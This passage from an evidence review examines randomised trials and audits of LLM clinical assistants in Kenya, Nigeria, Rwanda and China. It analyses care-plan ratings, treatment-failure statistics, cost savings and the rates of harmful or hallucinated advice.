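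That evening or the next day, the physician reviewed the laboratory results, finalised their own plan and then judged the health worker's plans from before and after the model's feedback, which the electronic record labelled A and B. For the first weeks a software error always put the unassisted plan first, so Abaluck and colleagues used only later patients for the ratings, 450 of whom had complete data. When physicians guessed which plan was assisted, they were right 58% of the time, slightly better than chance, and they favoured the plan they thought was assisted. Adjusting for these guesses made little difference to the results.

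In response to the model's feedback, health workers changed prescriptions in 54% of plans, diagnoses in 41% and tests in 33%. In 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them give better care.

The physicians mostly disagreed that feedback improved the plans. They found at least one treatment error in 64% of the plans written before feedback, and the rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points afterwards. The published margin of error runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2. Penda's 7-point fall in treatment errors, from a similar starting rate, lies outside that range, although the two studies defined errors differently. The physicians judged the two plans equally harmful in about half of cases, and in the rest they preferred the assisted plan only slightly more often than the original.

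Care plans improved slightly in some ways. The share that lacked a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%, and the share that lacked care instructions fell from 41% to 39%. However, tests that the physicians thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

The physicians also estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose by following each plan instead of the physician's own. Their scale included worked examples, such as 5 hours lost for giving a child an unnecessary antibiotic and 11 weeks for leaving a child's uncomplicated malaria untreated. The share of plans with the most severe losses fell by about one percentage point, which is suggestive but could be chance. Preventing a few very bad plans could matter more than the average effect, but 450 patients are too few to tell whether the feedback did so.

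A comparison of medicines, which needed no rating, produced much the same result. Before feedback, 81% of health workers' plans contained a medicine that the physician did not prescribe, and 66% lacked one that the physician did. With feedback, each figure fell by little more than a percentage point.

### Malaria, urinary infection and anaemia

The researchers used laboratory tests as a check that didn't depend on any doctor's opinion. Research staff asked patients about symptoms of malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, and offered a test to those with relevant symptoms if the physician had not already ordered one. For practical reasons, they limited urine tests to women and girls aged seven or over and anaemia tests to adults. They counted patients without symptoms or a test as negative.

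| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive patients, among those with a known result | 15 of 575 | 15 of 354 | 49 of 449 |
| Tests in health workers' plans before feedback | 364 | 31 | 48 |
| Tests in health workers' plans after feedback | 334 | 46 | 75 |
| Tests in physicians' plans | 147 | 15 | 22 |
| Positive patients tested under health workers' plans before feedback | 13 | 2 | 4 |
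| Positive patients tested under health workers' plans after feedback | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Positive patients tested under physicians' plans | 9 | 3 | 4 |

The feedback reduced wasteful malaria testing. Health workers had planned a test for more than half of all patients, although fewer than 3% had the disease, and they planned 30 fewer tests after feedback. Of these 30, 22 would have been negative, one would have been positive and seven had no result. In the positive case, the model's feedback was to "ensure the malaria RDT test is positive" (RDT means rapid diagnostic test) before treating. The health worker instead deleted the test and left the malaria medicine in the plan, so the model was not to blame for the missed test.

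The added tests were less useful. After feedback, health workers planned 27 more anaemia tests, which would have found one more case. That is a yield of about 4%, compared with 11% among all adults with a result, so the feedback was not directing tests to the people most likely to have anaemia. The 15 extra urine tests also found one more case. They cost about 50 US cents each, so they may still be worth doing, as Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge.

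The rate of treatment errors hardly changed. The researchers counted an error whenever a plan would have treated a patient for a condition they didn't have, or failed to correctly treat one they did have. Errors occurred in 7.4% of patient-condition pairs before feedback and 7.0% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sautmann and colleagues caution that the trial ran outside the malaria season, that the clinics' health workers were better trained than average, and that the workers knew nobody would carry out their plans. The season matters most for the one clear success, dropping malaria tests. This is fairly safe when few patients have malaria, but following the same advice in the rainy season could miss many more cases.

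It is also unclear which model produced the feedback, as the paper doesn't identify it. *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4, while the trial's registration lists o1-mini. Only o1-mini is a reasoning model, so the difference matters to anyone repeating the test.

### The same 59 patients, judged twice

Three academic physicians from Kano's university and teaching hospital, all with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients. Two of them judged each case without knowing which plan came after feedback. They had the notes, the on-site physician's plan and the test results, but never met the patients.

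The academic reviewers found errors in 63% of the plans written before feedback, and the rate fell by 15.8 percentage points afterwards. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found errors in 93% of plans before feedback, and the rate fell by 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The academic reviewers also judged the plan written after feedback to be the less harmful one more often than the plan written before it, by 25 points, whereas the on-site physicians slightly favored the earlier plan.

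This is the most direct evidence that the two ways of judging can give different results, because the patients, plans and model were the same. But the evidence is weak. The 15.8-point fall is statistically significant and the 3.6-point fall is not, but that doesn't establish that the two differ. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a difference of 12 points, give or take 13, so chance could just about explain it. The difference in doctors' preferences between plans is harder to explain by chance.

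The researchers also chose the 59 patients non-randomly, picking cases in which the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. This explains why the on-site physicians' starting rate was so high. It may also have hidden some improvement, because a plan that goes from three errors to two still counts as a plan with an error. The 15.8 points therefore cannot be taken as what academic reviewers would have found across all 660 patients.

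### How a better note can pass for better care

One of Penda's records shows the difficulty. A ten-month-old had had loose stools for several days, and AI Consult gave a yellow warning that the note lacked their frequency and quantity, which matter for judging the risk of dehydration. The clinician then added that the child passed a small, non-watery stool every four to six hours.

The clinician may have gone back and asked the mother, which would be better care. Or the mother may have already given this information and the clinician hadn't typed it, in which case only the note improved. A clinician in a hurry could also write something plausible to satisfy the software. A physician who reads the finished record cannot tell which of these happened, and would rightly score the longer note higher.

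The effect can spread from the history to the scores for diagnosis and treatment. Penda's raters were told to give the lowest treatment score to an antibiotic with no indication "based on documented findings", and the lowest diagnosis score to a diagnosis that the documented findings didn't support. Suppose two clinicians each see pus on the tonsils of a child with a sore throat, and both prescribe the same penicillin. If only one writes down the pus, that clinician's prescription may look correct and the other's may count as an error.

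Some of the improvement in Penda's records may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it, and the largest relative fall in errors was in history and examination. The share of records in which the physicians found no examination of the relevant body systems fell from 45% to 34%. Penda had also coached clinicians with the tool to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, which would probably make the notes fuller even without advice from a model.

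But better notes are unlikely to explain the whole benefit. In several published examples, the clinician removed an unsuitable medicine after an alert, which changes what the patient takes home. A plan with the right treatment but no recorded advice still scored 4, so missing advice alone could not count as a treatment error. Visits with AI Consult also lasted longer (a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0), although some of the extra time must have gone on typing and reading alerts. A fuller note also has some value in itself if another clinician sees the patient next.

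Sparse notes can limit the model's advice as well as the reviewer's judgement. To test this in Kano, the researchers kept each health worker's plan but replaced the patient description with the physician's, then asked the model for feedback again. Its recommendations on tests moved somewhat closer to the physician's choices, but its recommendations on prescriptions did not clearly improve. Poor notes therefore seem to explain only a small part of the disappointing result, unless the physicians' notes also omitted important information.

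### The case against the on-site physicians

A doctor who has met the patient knows more than someone who has only read the notes, but can still be wrong. The Kano physicians judged each plan against their own diagnosis and treatment, so they could have marked down a reasonable alternative. They chose few tests, and would have missed 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia and 6 of the 15 with malaria. The health workers' unassisted plans missed two of the malaria cases, so some of what the physicians judged unnecessary may have been useful.

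They also had information that the health worker never received, because patients sometimes tell a second clinician things they did not tell the first. Feedback on the health worker's note could not supply that information. The gap raises the error rate of both plans equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but a model can't be expected to remove all of those errors.

There are good reasons not to apply the Kano result to every assistant. Health workers in Kano got one written response to a finished plan, with no coaching and no alerts during the visit, which is arguably weaker help than AI Consult gives. OpenAI also reports that o3 scored twice as high as the earlier GPT-4o on HealthBench, its own test of answers to health questions, and newer models may well give better advice than either. But we don't know whether AI Consult would do better under the same test, because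 no independent doctor examined Penda's patients and then judged the plans.

In the World Bank's version of their paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support for frontline workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. That is a broad conclusion from one prompt in two clinics. The study gives good support for the narrower finding that health workers can change many of their plans and be pleased with the help while a doctor who knows the patient sees little benefit.

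### Who was right about high blood pressure

When the researchers went through the 59 cases by hand, the disagreement seemed to come mainly from those involving uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's feedback led health workers to do more about it, and the academic reviewers gave them much more credit for this than the on-site physicians did.

The model had instructions to treat hypertension as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease, but it didn't always follow them. In an example from the paper, a health worker planned to give naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, to a woman with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The model's first piece of advice was to measure the pressure again and, if it was still high, to start or adjust treatment before giving the painkiller. It explained that drugs like naproxen can raise blood pressure.

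The academic reviewers may well have been right to value such advice. High blood pressure often causes no symptoms for years before it leads to a stroke or heart disease, so a doctor focused on a painful leg can easily give it too little weight. The reviewers had more training than the on-site physicians and may have understood the long-term risk better. If so, they saw a benefit in the notes that the doctors in the clinic overlooked.

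The on-site physicians may instead have doubted that the extra treatment would work. Patients had come about something else, and some may not have wanted to take daily tablets for a condition they couldn't feel. According to the model's instructions, patients rarely return to the clinic, which makes it hard to adjust a dose or even confirm that blood pressure is persistently high. Abaluck and colleagues offer both explanations and do not choose between them.

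The doctors disagree about what will happen to the patient after the visit, so more ratings wouldn't settle the question. Researchers would have to find out how many of these patients were still taking their medicine months later and whether their blood pressure had come down. The Kenyan trial's two-week follow-up would be far too short for this.

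## Whether patients do better

Ratings of care plans don't measure what happens to patients after they leave the clinic, so Agweyu and colleagues followed patients in their Kenyan trial for two weeks. They found no clear difference in treatment failure, which occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the estimate pointed to fewer failures with the tool. The trial was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none, and much too small to rule out rare but serious harm.

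### How the trial worked

A statistician randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Clinicians stayed in the same group throughout, and patients were counted in their clinician's group. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who later phoned them knew which clinicians had the tool. The trial excluded routine visits such as vaccinations and people who could not be contacted afterwards. It also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, so it offers little evidence about the sickest patients.

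Agweyu and colleagues report using the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began on 22 April, so either the model changed during the trial or the date is wrong. They describe the tool as almost identical to the one in Penda's earlier study.

Treatment failure meant any of three events within 14 days: a return to primary care with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and kept trying daily if nobody answered. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event independently, and a third decided if they disagreed. The panel did not know the clinician's group or the model's output.

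The researchers lost touch with only 90 of 9,702 patients, very good follow-up for a trial of this size. More of the missing patients were in the group treated with the tool (61, against 29 without it), but this would matter only if they did far worse than everyone else. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients, because the researchers also excluded 11 who withdrew and 254 who had seen more than one clinical officer. Two authors, Korom and Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda, but statisticians from outside the company did the analysis.

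### More failures in the count, fewer in the estimate

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 of 4,654 without it. At equal rates, the group with the tool would have had about 95 failures, so it had about seven more than expected. However, the adjusted odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure with and without the tool, was 0.77. Because failure was rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, which means roughly 23% fewer failures with the tool.

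The two results can differ because the groups were spread very unevenly across the 16 clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. At Kawangware the numbers were 329 and 24. If some clinics have sicker patients than others, the raw totals partly compare one clinic with another. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

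| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 250 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,250 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,250 (1.6%) |

Patients do better with the tool in each clinic but worse when the clinics are combined, because most patients with the tool come from the clinic where failures are common. The trial's statistical model reduces this distortion by allowing each clinic its own failure rate. It also allows each clinical officer a separate rate, which matters because officers averaged only about two failures each, so a few with many more could skew the raw count.

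The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, and it was the trial's main analysis from the start. But the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, or from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. The raw count is also inconclusive. A simple calculation that ignores differences between clinicians gives a range from about 4 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 7 more.

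The trial did not establish whether the tool reduces treatment failures, and both the press and the paper have put the result too strongly. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That decrease appears only after adjustment. Before adjustment, slightly more patients had a treatment failure with the tool than without it. The paper's abstract errs in the other direction when it states that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", since the interval around the estimate includes a large reduction.

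Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. With only about 12 failures per clinic, the pull is strong.

### A trial sized to detect a halving

The researchers calculated that a trial of 9,000 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, if the fall was real. They write that failures were rarer than expected, but the 2.0% rate in the group without the tool matches the rate they had planned for. The real problem was their assumption that the tool might halve failures, which would require at least half of all failures to come from mistakes that are visible in the record, that the model flags and that the clinician then corrects.

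Detecting a smaller benefit requires a much larger trial. Under the researchers' own assumptions about baseline risk, clustering and dropout, the standard formula gives a sample size of about 43,000 patients to detect a 23% fall and about 240,000 to detect a 10% fall. Enrolling 43,000 would be expensive but feasible, taking about a year at the trial's pace.

This seems to conflict with Mateen's statement that a trial would need about 139,000 people. Michigan Public applies his figure to treatment failures, but it fits hospital admissions and deaths better. PATH had commissioned two outside academics to calculate the size of a trial measuring those events, which, according to the paper, would need more than 100,000 patients. By the same formula, 139,000 patients would be about enough to detect a 30% fall in admissions and deaths.

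Even a small benefit could be worth the price. If the tool really prevents 5 failures per 1,000 patients, using it for 200 patients would prevent one failure on average and cost about $8 in model fees.

The trial may also have understated what the tool can do:

- Clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could talk about cases.
- For a short time, a software error gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult, which affected 45 visits.
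- Some of the comparison group had probably just used the tool for 11 weeks in Penda's earlier study, and may have remembered what it taught them.
- The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda's earlier study included coaching.
- Penda's own audits leave less to improve than in a typical clinic.

All of these would tend to shrink the measured difference, but none is evidence that a larger benefit exists.

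### What two weeks of follow-up can miss

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public that she thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert then flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a whoosh through the stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect and started the boy on medicines. Njeri said that without the alert, he would have just gone home.

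One story cannot show how often this happens, and nobody collects the cases in which an assistant fails to flag a defect. But the story does show a weakness in how the trial measured treatment failure. If Njeri had sent the boy home without finding the defect and his cold had cleared up, his case would most likely not have counted as a failure.

Return visits are also an ambiguous sign. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary of the trial published before enrolment began, lists one aim as reducing the number of patients who come back with unresolved problems. But if AI Consult leads clinicians to explain more fully which symptoms patients should come back for, more patients may return, and this better care would count against the tool. Conversely, a patient who stayed ill but couldn't afford a second visit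 might not count as a failure.

Penda's earlier study used a simpler measure, whether patients said in routine follow-up calls that they were feeling better. Among those with a recorded answer, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said they were not, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. Korom and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no recorded answer. For every 1,000 patients in each group, roughly 400 answered, and about 15 of those treated with the tool and 17 of those treated without it said they were not feeling better. The difference would disappear if the 600 who didn't answer included two more such patients in the tool group than in the other group.

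### Better notes, but the same prescriptions for fever

The panel also rated the records of 2,000 consultations without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, for the treatment plan and for the completeness of the note. These results agree with the ratings in Penda's earlier study, but both sets of ratings depend on what clinicians write down.

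Agweyu and colleagues also counted what clinicians did for a few common conditions. These counts, which depend less on how well someone writes, show no clear improvement.

| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever of 38°C or more who received antibiotics | 135 of 170 (79%) | 110 of 145 (76%) |
| Antimalarial prescriptions given without a positive test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
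| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) |
| Newly diagnosed adults who started blood pressure treatment | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) |
| Young children diagnosed with malnutrition, among those assessed | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) |
| Eligible children referred to a nutritionist | 35 of 120 (29%) | 44 of 130 (34%) |

Most of these groups are small, so the tool could have changed prescribing for fever or malaria without the trial detecting it. The blood pressure figures come from more patients. In Kano, the model's feedback had led health workers to do more about high blood pressure. At Penda, however, clinicians with the tool diagnosed and treated it slightly less often, though this difference could be due to chance.

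One of these comparisons was statistically significant, and it favoured care without the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult classified fewer adults as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50% against 54%). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model had recognised some of these patients as already diabetic, which would make a risk assessment unnecessary. That is possible, but almost the same number of patients were diagnosed with diabetes in each group (32 with the tool and 33 without). The researchers did not adjust for the number of outcomes they tested, so one result of this size could easily be due to chance.

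Among the 826 patients who completed a satisfaction survey, the typical score was 4 out of 5 in both groups, and 95% thought the consultation was the right length. The median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, which should reassure clinics worried by the longer visits in Penda's earlier study.

### The 15-cent saving

Spending on antibiotics averaged $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it. After adjustment, the saving was 15 cents per patient, with a range from 4 to 25 cents. The model cost 4 cents per patient, which leaves a net saving of 11 cents. At 400,000 visits a year, that would come to about $44,000.

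The reason for the saving is unclear, because antibiotic prescribing for fever hardly changed. Clinicians may have chosen cheaper drugs, which is the University of Birmingham's explanation. They may also have prescribed slightly fewer antibiotics across all patients, a change too small to show up among the 315 with a fever. The researchers looked at spending on many types of medicine after the trial, so the saving needs confirming in another study.

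The 4 cents per patient covers only the model's fees, not the electronic record, the work of connecting the model to it, staff training or any checking of the output. Penda and its software supplier charge outsiders who want a test copy of the system $700 for setup and up to $500 a month for hosting. That $500 would cover the model's fees for about 12,500 patients.

Who keeps the saving also matters. In a public clinic that supplies free medicines, the health service would pay for the model and spend less on drugs. In a private clinic, the patient or an insurer would spend less on antibiotics, while the clinic would pay for the model and lose income from antibiotic sales.

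### Serious events and the rule of three

During the trial, 27 patients went into hospital and 6 died. A study physician and then the expert panel reviewed each case, with an independent safety board overseeing the process. They judged that AI Consult had caused none of the hospital admissions or deaths.

It is hard to judge whether the assistant contributed to harm when the likely harm is an omission. If a clinician misses a serious illness and the assistant shows a green tick, the tick may discourage a second look. But a reviewer would see a missed diagnosis like those that happen without any software.

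Comparing the two groups doesn't require deciding what caused each event. In the main analysis, 14 patients died or were admitted to hospital with the tool and 17 without it. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool might prevent most serious events or nearly double them. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that this is not evidence that care with the tool is equally safe, although they call it "safe" in their abstract.

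If a study of *n* patients finds no serious events caused by the tool, the upper limit on the risk per patient is about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each patient has a probability *p* of such an event, the probability of seeing none among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so any higher risk would probably have produced at least one event.

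With 4,693 patients and no attributed event, the upper limit is 3/4,693, or about 1 in 1,560. Across Penda's 400,000 annual visits, that is up to 256 serious events a year. If only the 62% of visits that met the earlier study's criteria carry this risk, the limit falls to about 160. Both figures are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. But the calculation assumes that the reviewers recognised every event the tool caused. If the tool did cause one of the 14, the upper limit for 400,000 visits would rise to about 400.

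In Penda's earlier study, Korom and colleagues found no case in the company's patient safety reports in which AI Consult's advice actively caused harm. This is less reassuring than it seems, because safety reports depend on staff hearing about a problem and writing it down, and a clinic may never learn that a patient died at home. With roughly 20,000 visits in the group that had the tool, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 60 events a year, but only if somebody had looked for events in every patient.

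Researchers would have to follow 30,000 patients as carefully as the trial did, and find no serious event caused by the tool, to lower the upper limit on the rate of such events to 1 in 10,000. Even then, the tool could be causing up to 40 a year at Penda. The trial has not established a benefit or a harm, but the tool may prevent about 2,000 treatment failures a year, most of them probably minor, and may cause up to 256 serious events.

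### Chatbots that patients use themselves

Jonathan Chen, a Stanford medical professor who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that AI may have its greatest effect by giving more people timely care, perhaps by dealing with patients directly. Two large randomised trials in China have tested chatbots for patients that used small OpenAI models. Agweyu and colleagues cite both alongside their own findings, but neither trial measured whether patients recovered.

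Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 2,069 people at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, some patients spent about three and a half minutes answering a chatbot's questions, alone or with help from staff. The chatbot then wrote a referral report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. A comparison group went straight to the specialist.

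Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone, 29% less than the 4.4 minutes for the comparison group. Patients who had used the chatbot also found it easier to communicate with the doctor (4.0 against 3.4 out of 5), but they knew they had used it, which may have affected their answers. Specialists rated the referral report's usefulness at 3.7 with the chatbot and 1.7 without it, but the comparison report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any medical history would have made it more useful.

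The specialists' own notes did not differ detectably between the groups in diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. The result also gives no evidence that the reports improved the doctors' decisions. The chatbot may save time in a crowded hospital, but a specialist still saw every patient, and clinics in Nairobi and Kano lack that kind of supervision.

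Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, studied something closer to the home health adviser that Gates has in mind. They recruited 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, more than half of them in rural areas. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, and the groups differed in whether they first had access to short training videos on how to use it, so the trial could not show whether the chatbot itself was better than usual care. The researchers had wanted a usual-care group, but there were too few primary care doctors, and many were unwilling to have their consultations recorded.

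The main outcome was how well people understood their health needs, as judged from their conversations with the chatbot. People who were offered the videos scored 2.95, and the others scored 2.34. Both groups rated their own understanding much higher, at about 3.8 and 3.7. The videos narrowed this gap but did not close it. This is a concern when people use such a chatbot at home, because those who overestimate what they know may put off seeing a clinician.

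Li and colleagues also compared the chatbot's conversations with 110 recorded clinic consultations, and evaluators rated the chatbot's diagnoses much higher. This comparison was not randomised and covered only what people said. In 39% of the recordings, the clinician also examined the patient, for instance by listening to the chest or measuring blood pressure, which a chatbot cannot do.

The researchers reported that all of the chatbot's responses, across 2,113 conversations, were safe and free of invented information. By the rule of three, the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be as high as about 1 in 700. The researchers had also told participants not to act on the advice without a clinician, so even a complete follow-up of their health would have shown little about unsupervised use.

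### The other African trials

*Trials for LLM-supported clinical decisions in African primary healthcare* (Mateen, Menon and colleagues, 2025) announced a wider research programme. PATH's *Large language models for health equity* lists trials in Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. As of early December 2026, only the Kenyan trial appears to have published results.

The Nigerian trial of the telephone service in Kano and Oyo began recruiting patients on 26 June 2025. PATH planned to include 100 health workers and about 3,000 patient encounters. Medical experts were to read the transcripts the same day and, if an answer was unsafe, call the health worker and try to reach the patient. This protects the people in the trial, but it also means that the trial will test the service with expert review in place. Patients might come to more harm if health workers used the service without that review.

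In two Rwandan districts, Nyabihu and Musanze, community health workers recorded their consultations on a smartphone, and a model used the transcripts to suggest diagnoses, treatment and whether to refer the patient. The workers never saw these suggestions. This design, set out in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025), can test the quality of the model's advice without risk to patients, but it cannot show whether the advice would help them.

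PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) gave September 2025 as the date for the Rwandan results. Mateen hoped that a phase 3 trial, a large test of whether a treatment or tool works in practice, would follow by the end of that year. Such a trial could provide the first evidence on patient outcomes from outside Penda's clinics if health workers receive the AI's advice and researchers follow their patients.

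## How often the advice is wrong or harmful

Three reviews of AI Consult put the share of unsafe advice at 0%, 7.8% and 4.2%. The gap between the first two is too large to be due to chance. The reviews used different judges, cases and definitions of harm, and the definitions probably explain much of the gap. The 4.2% covers only the assistant's most severe warnings, so it leaves out every mistake the assistant did not flag.

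| Review | Advice reviewed | Reviewers | Unsafe or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's audit, 2024 | Version 1, 100 random cases | Penda's quality team | 0 of 99 usable cases |
| Review of records, July to September 2024 | Version 1 (GPT-4o), first response in 1,469 visits | 30 Kenyan physicians | 115 (7.8%), of which 37 major |
| Trial, April to July 2025 | Version 2 (GPT-4o), 1,000 red alerts | The trial's expert panel | 42 (4.2%), of which 11 clearly unsafe |

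### Why Penda's audit found nothing unsafe

Penda's quality team scored each response from 1 to 5. A 5 meant outstanding feedback that suited the clinic, a 3 meant neutral feedback, and a 1 meant actively harmful feedback, such as advice that encouraged unnecessary tests or a wrong treatment. Korom and colleagues report 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes. The remaining case had too little documentation to assess.

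If the true rate of harmful advice was 7.8%, the chance that all 99 responses were safe is 0.922⁹⁹, or about 3 in 10,000. However, the physicians who found the 7.8% classed only 37 of their 115 harmful responses as major concerns, or 2.5% of all responses. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 responses is about 8%. So if Penda's team marked down only serious problems, the two reviews are barely compatible.

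The scoring method may also have hidden some harm. A response with five sound suggestions and one bad one could easily earn an overall score of 3 or 4, whereas the later reviewers had to record separately whether a response contained anything harmful. At the rate of harm they found, about eight of the 99 responses would have contained something harmful. Penda's team gave 14 of the 99 a neutral 3, and rescoring those 14 with the later questions would show how much of the gap in harm rates comes from the definition of harm.

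Differences between the reviewers may matter too. Penda's team was judging its own company's product, while the later panel consisted of practising doctors who had a half-day of training and were told to rely mainly on Kenyan guidelines. The panel was not fully independent of Penda, though, because the company had hired its members, and two Penda employees, Korom and Kiptinness, were among the four people who set the reference answers for the panel's practice cases.

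The cases also differed. Version 1 offered four kinds of feedback, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. The physicians reviewed only the most detailed kind, which ran to several paragraphs and so had more room for mistakes than a shorter answer. Clinicians sometimes asked again during a visit, but the physicians read only the first response, so the rate per visit may be slightly higher than 7.8%.

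Even taken at face value, the audit was too small to show that harmful advice was rare. It found no harmful responses in 99 cases, but by the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as 3%. Clinicians used the assistant in 36,670 visits from July to September 2024, so a 3% rate would have meant about 1,100 visits with harmful advice. Korom and colleagues nevertheless write that the audit helped give Penda's leaders the confidence to try the tool more widely.

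### The kinds of harm

Unsuitable medicines and omitted diagnoses were the most common faults in both the assistant's advice and the notes that clinicians had written before asking for it.

| Fault | In 115 harmful responses | In 547 clinicians' notes with a safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable medicine | 54 (47%) | 272 (50%) |
| Important possible diagnosis omitted | 37 (32%) | 230 (42%) |
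| Wrong diagnosis | 17 (15%) | 120 (22%) |
| Wrong or unsafe dose | 6 (5%) | 61 (11%) |
| Unsuitable test | 3 (3%) | 46 (8%) |
| Unsuited to the local culture or setting | 3 (3%) | 5 (1%) |
| Other | 24 (21%) | 66 (12%) |

Some responses had more than one fault. The paper reports 46.2% and 31.6% for the two most common faults, but these figures don't match its own counts. The percentages in the table come from the counts.

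The two columns may look alike partly because the assistant often went along with the clinician's mistake. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the cases flagged as major and found that many were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. The phrase "actively harmful recommendations" in their abstract is therefore too strong for many of these cases.

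If a clinician has already planned the wrong antibiotic and the assistant approves it, the patient is no worse off than without the assistant, unless the approval stops the clinician from reconsidering. But if the assistant suggests a wrong antibiotic that the clinician had not considered, it creates a new risk. The 7.8% includes both cases, and separate counts would be more useful to a clinic deciding whether to use the tool.

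The paper gives an example of each problem. The assistant failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen, which can be a sign of a dangerous pregnancy outside the womb. In another visit, a clinician followed its advice and prescribed an unsuitable antibiotic. In a third, the advice repeated the wording of Penda's instructions instead of addressing what the patient needed.

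The rate of major concerns also depends heavily on who was reviewing. One physician reported 10 of the 37 major concerns. No reviewer read more than about 120 records, so this physician found a major concern in at least 8% of the records they read, against about 2% for everyone else. Only a tenth of the visits were checked by a second physician. The published range for major concerns, 1.8% to 3.5%, accounts for chance in which visits were chosen but not for differences between reviewers.

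Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 visits, and Penda's follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

### Advice that follows the guidelines and is still harmful

The same physicians found that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses (99%) followed Kenyan guidelines. Only 14 did not, so the physicians must have counted at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses as following the guidelines.

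One reason is that the 99% includes responses that only "mostly" agreed. A detailed response contains many recommendations, and a single bad one is enough to make the response harmful. If each response made ten recommendations, each with a 99.2% chance of being safe, about 7.7% of responses would contain at least one harmful recommendation.

If a diagnosis is mistaken and the model does not flag it, the advice can also correctly follow the guideline for the wrong disease, as could happen with Penda's earlier rule-based reminders. A model that can flag a mistaken diagnosis should do better, but about a third of the harmful responses still involved an omitted diagnosis.

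Sivanathan and colleagues use these figures to argue that the assistant's high average performance "did not prevent tail harm; it obscured it." They are right that agreement with guidelines is a poor measure of safety. A clinic choosing between two assistants would learn more by checking how often each makes serious errors and reading those errors.

### Invented and misread facts

Language models sometimes state things that are untrue or that weren't in the information they were given, which researchers call hallucination. Agweyu and colleagues defined it broadly to include both fabricated and clinically inaccurate information, and the physicians found it in 50 responses (3.4%).

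In 14 of these, the model misread a drug name or an abbreviation. For example, it took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision, when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In eight, it contradicted the clinician's notes. In another eight, it misjudged a measurement. For example, it treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, where slightly lower readings are normal because the city is at an altitude of about 1,800 metres. The reviewers' comments on the other 20 did not make clear what was wrong.

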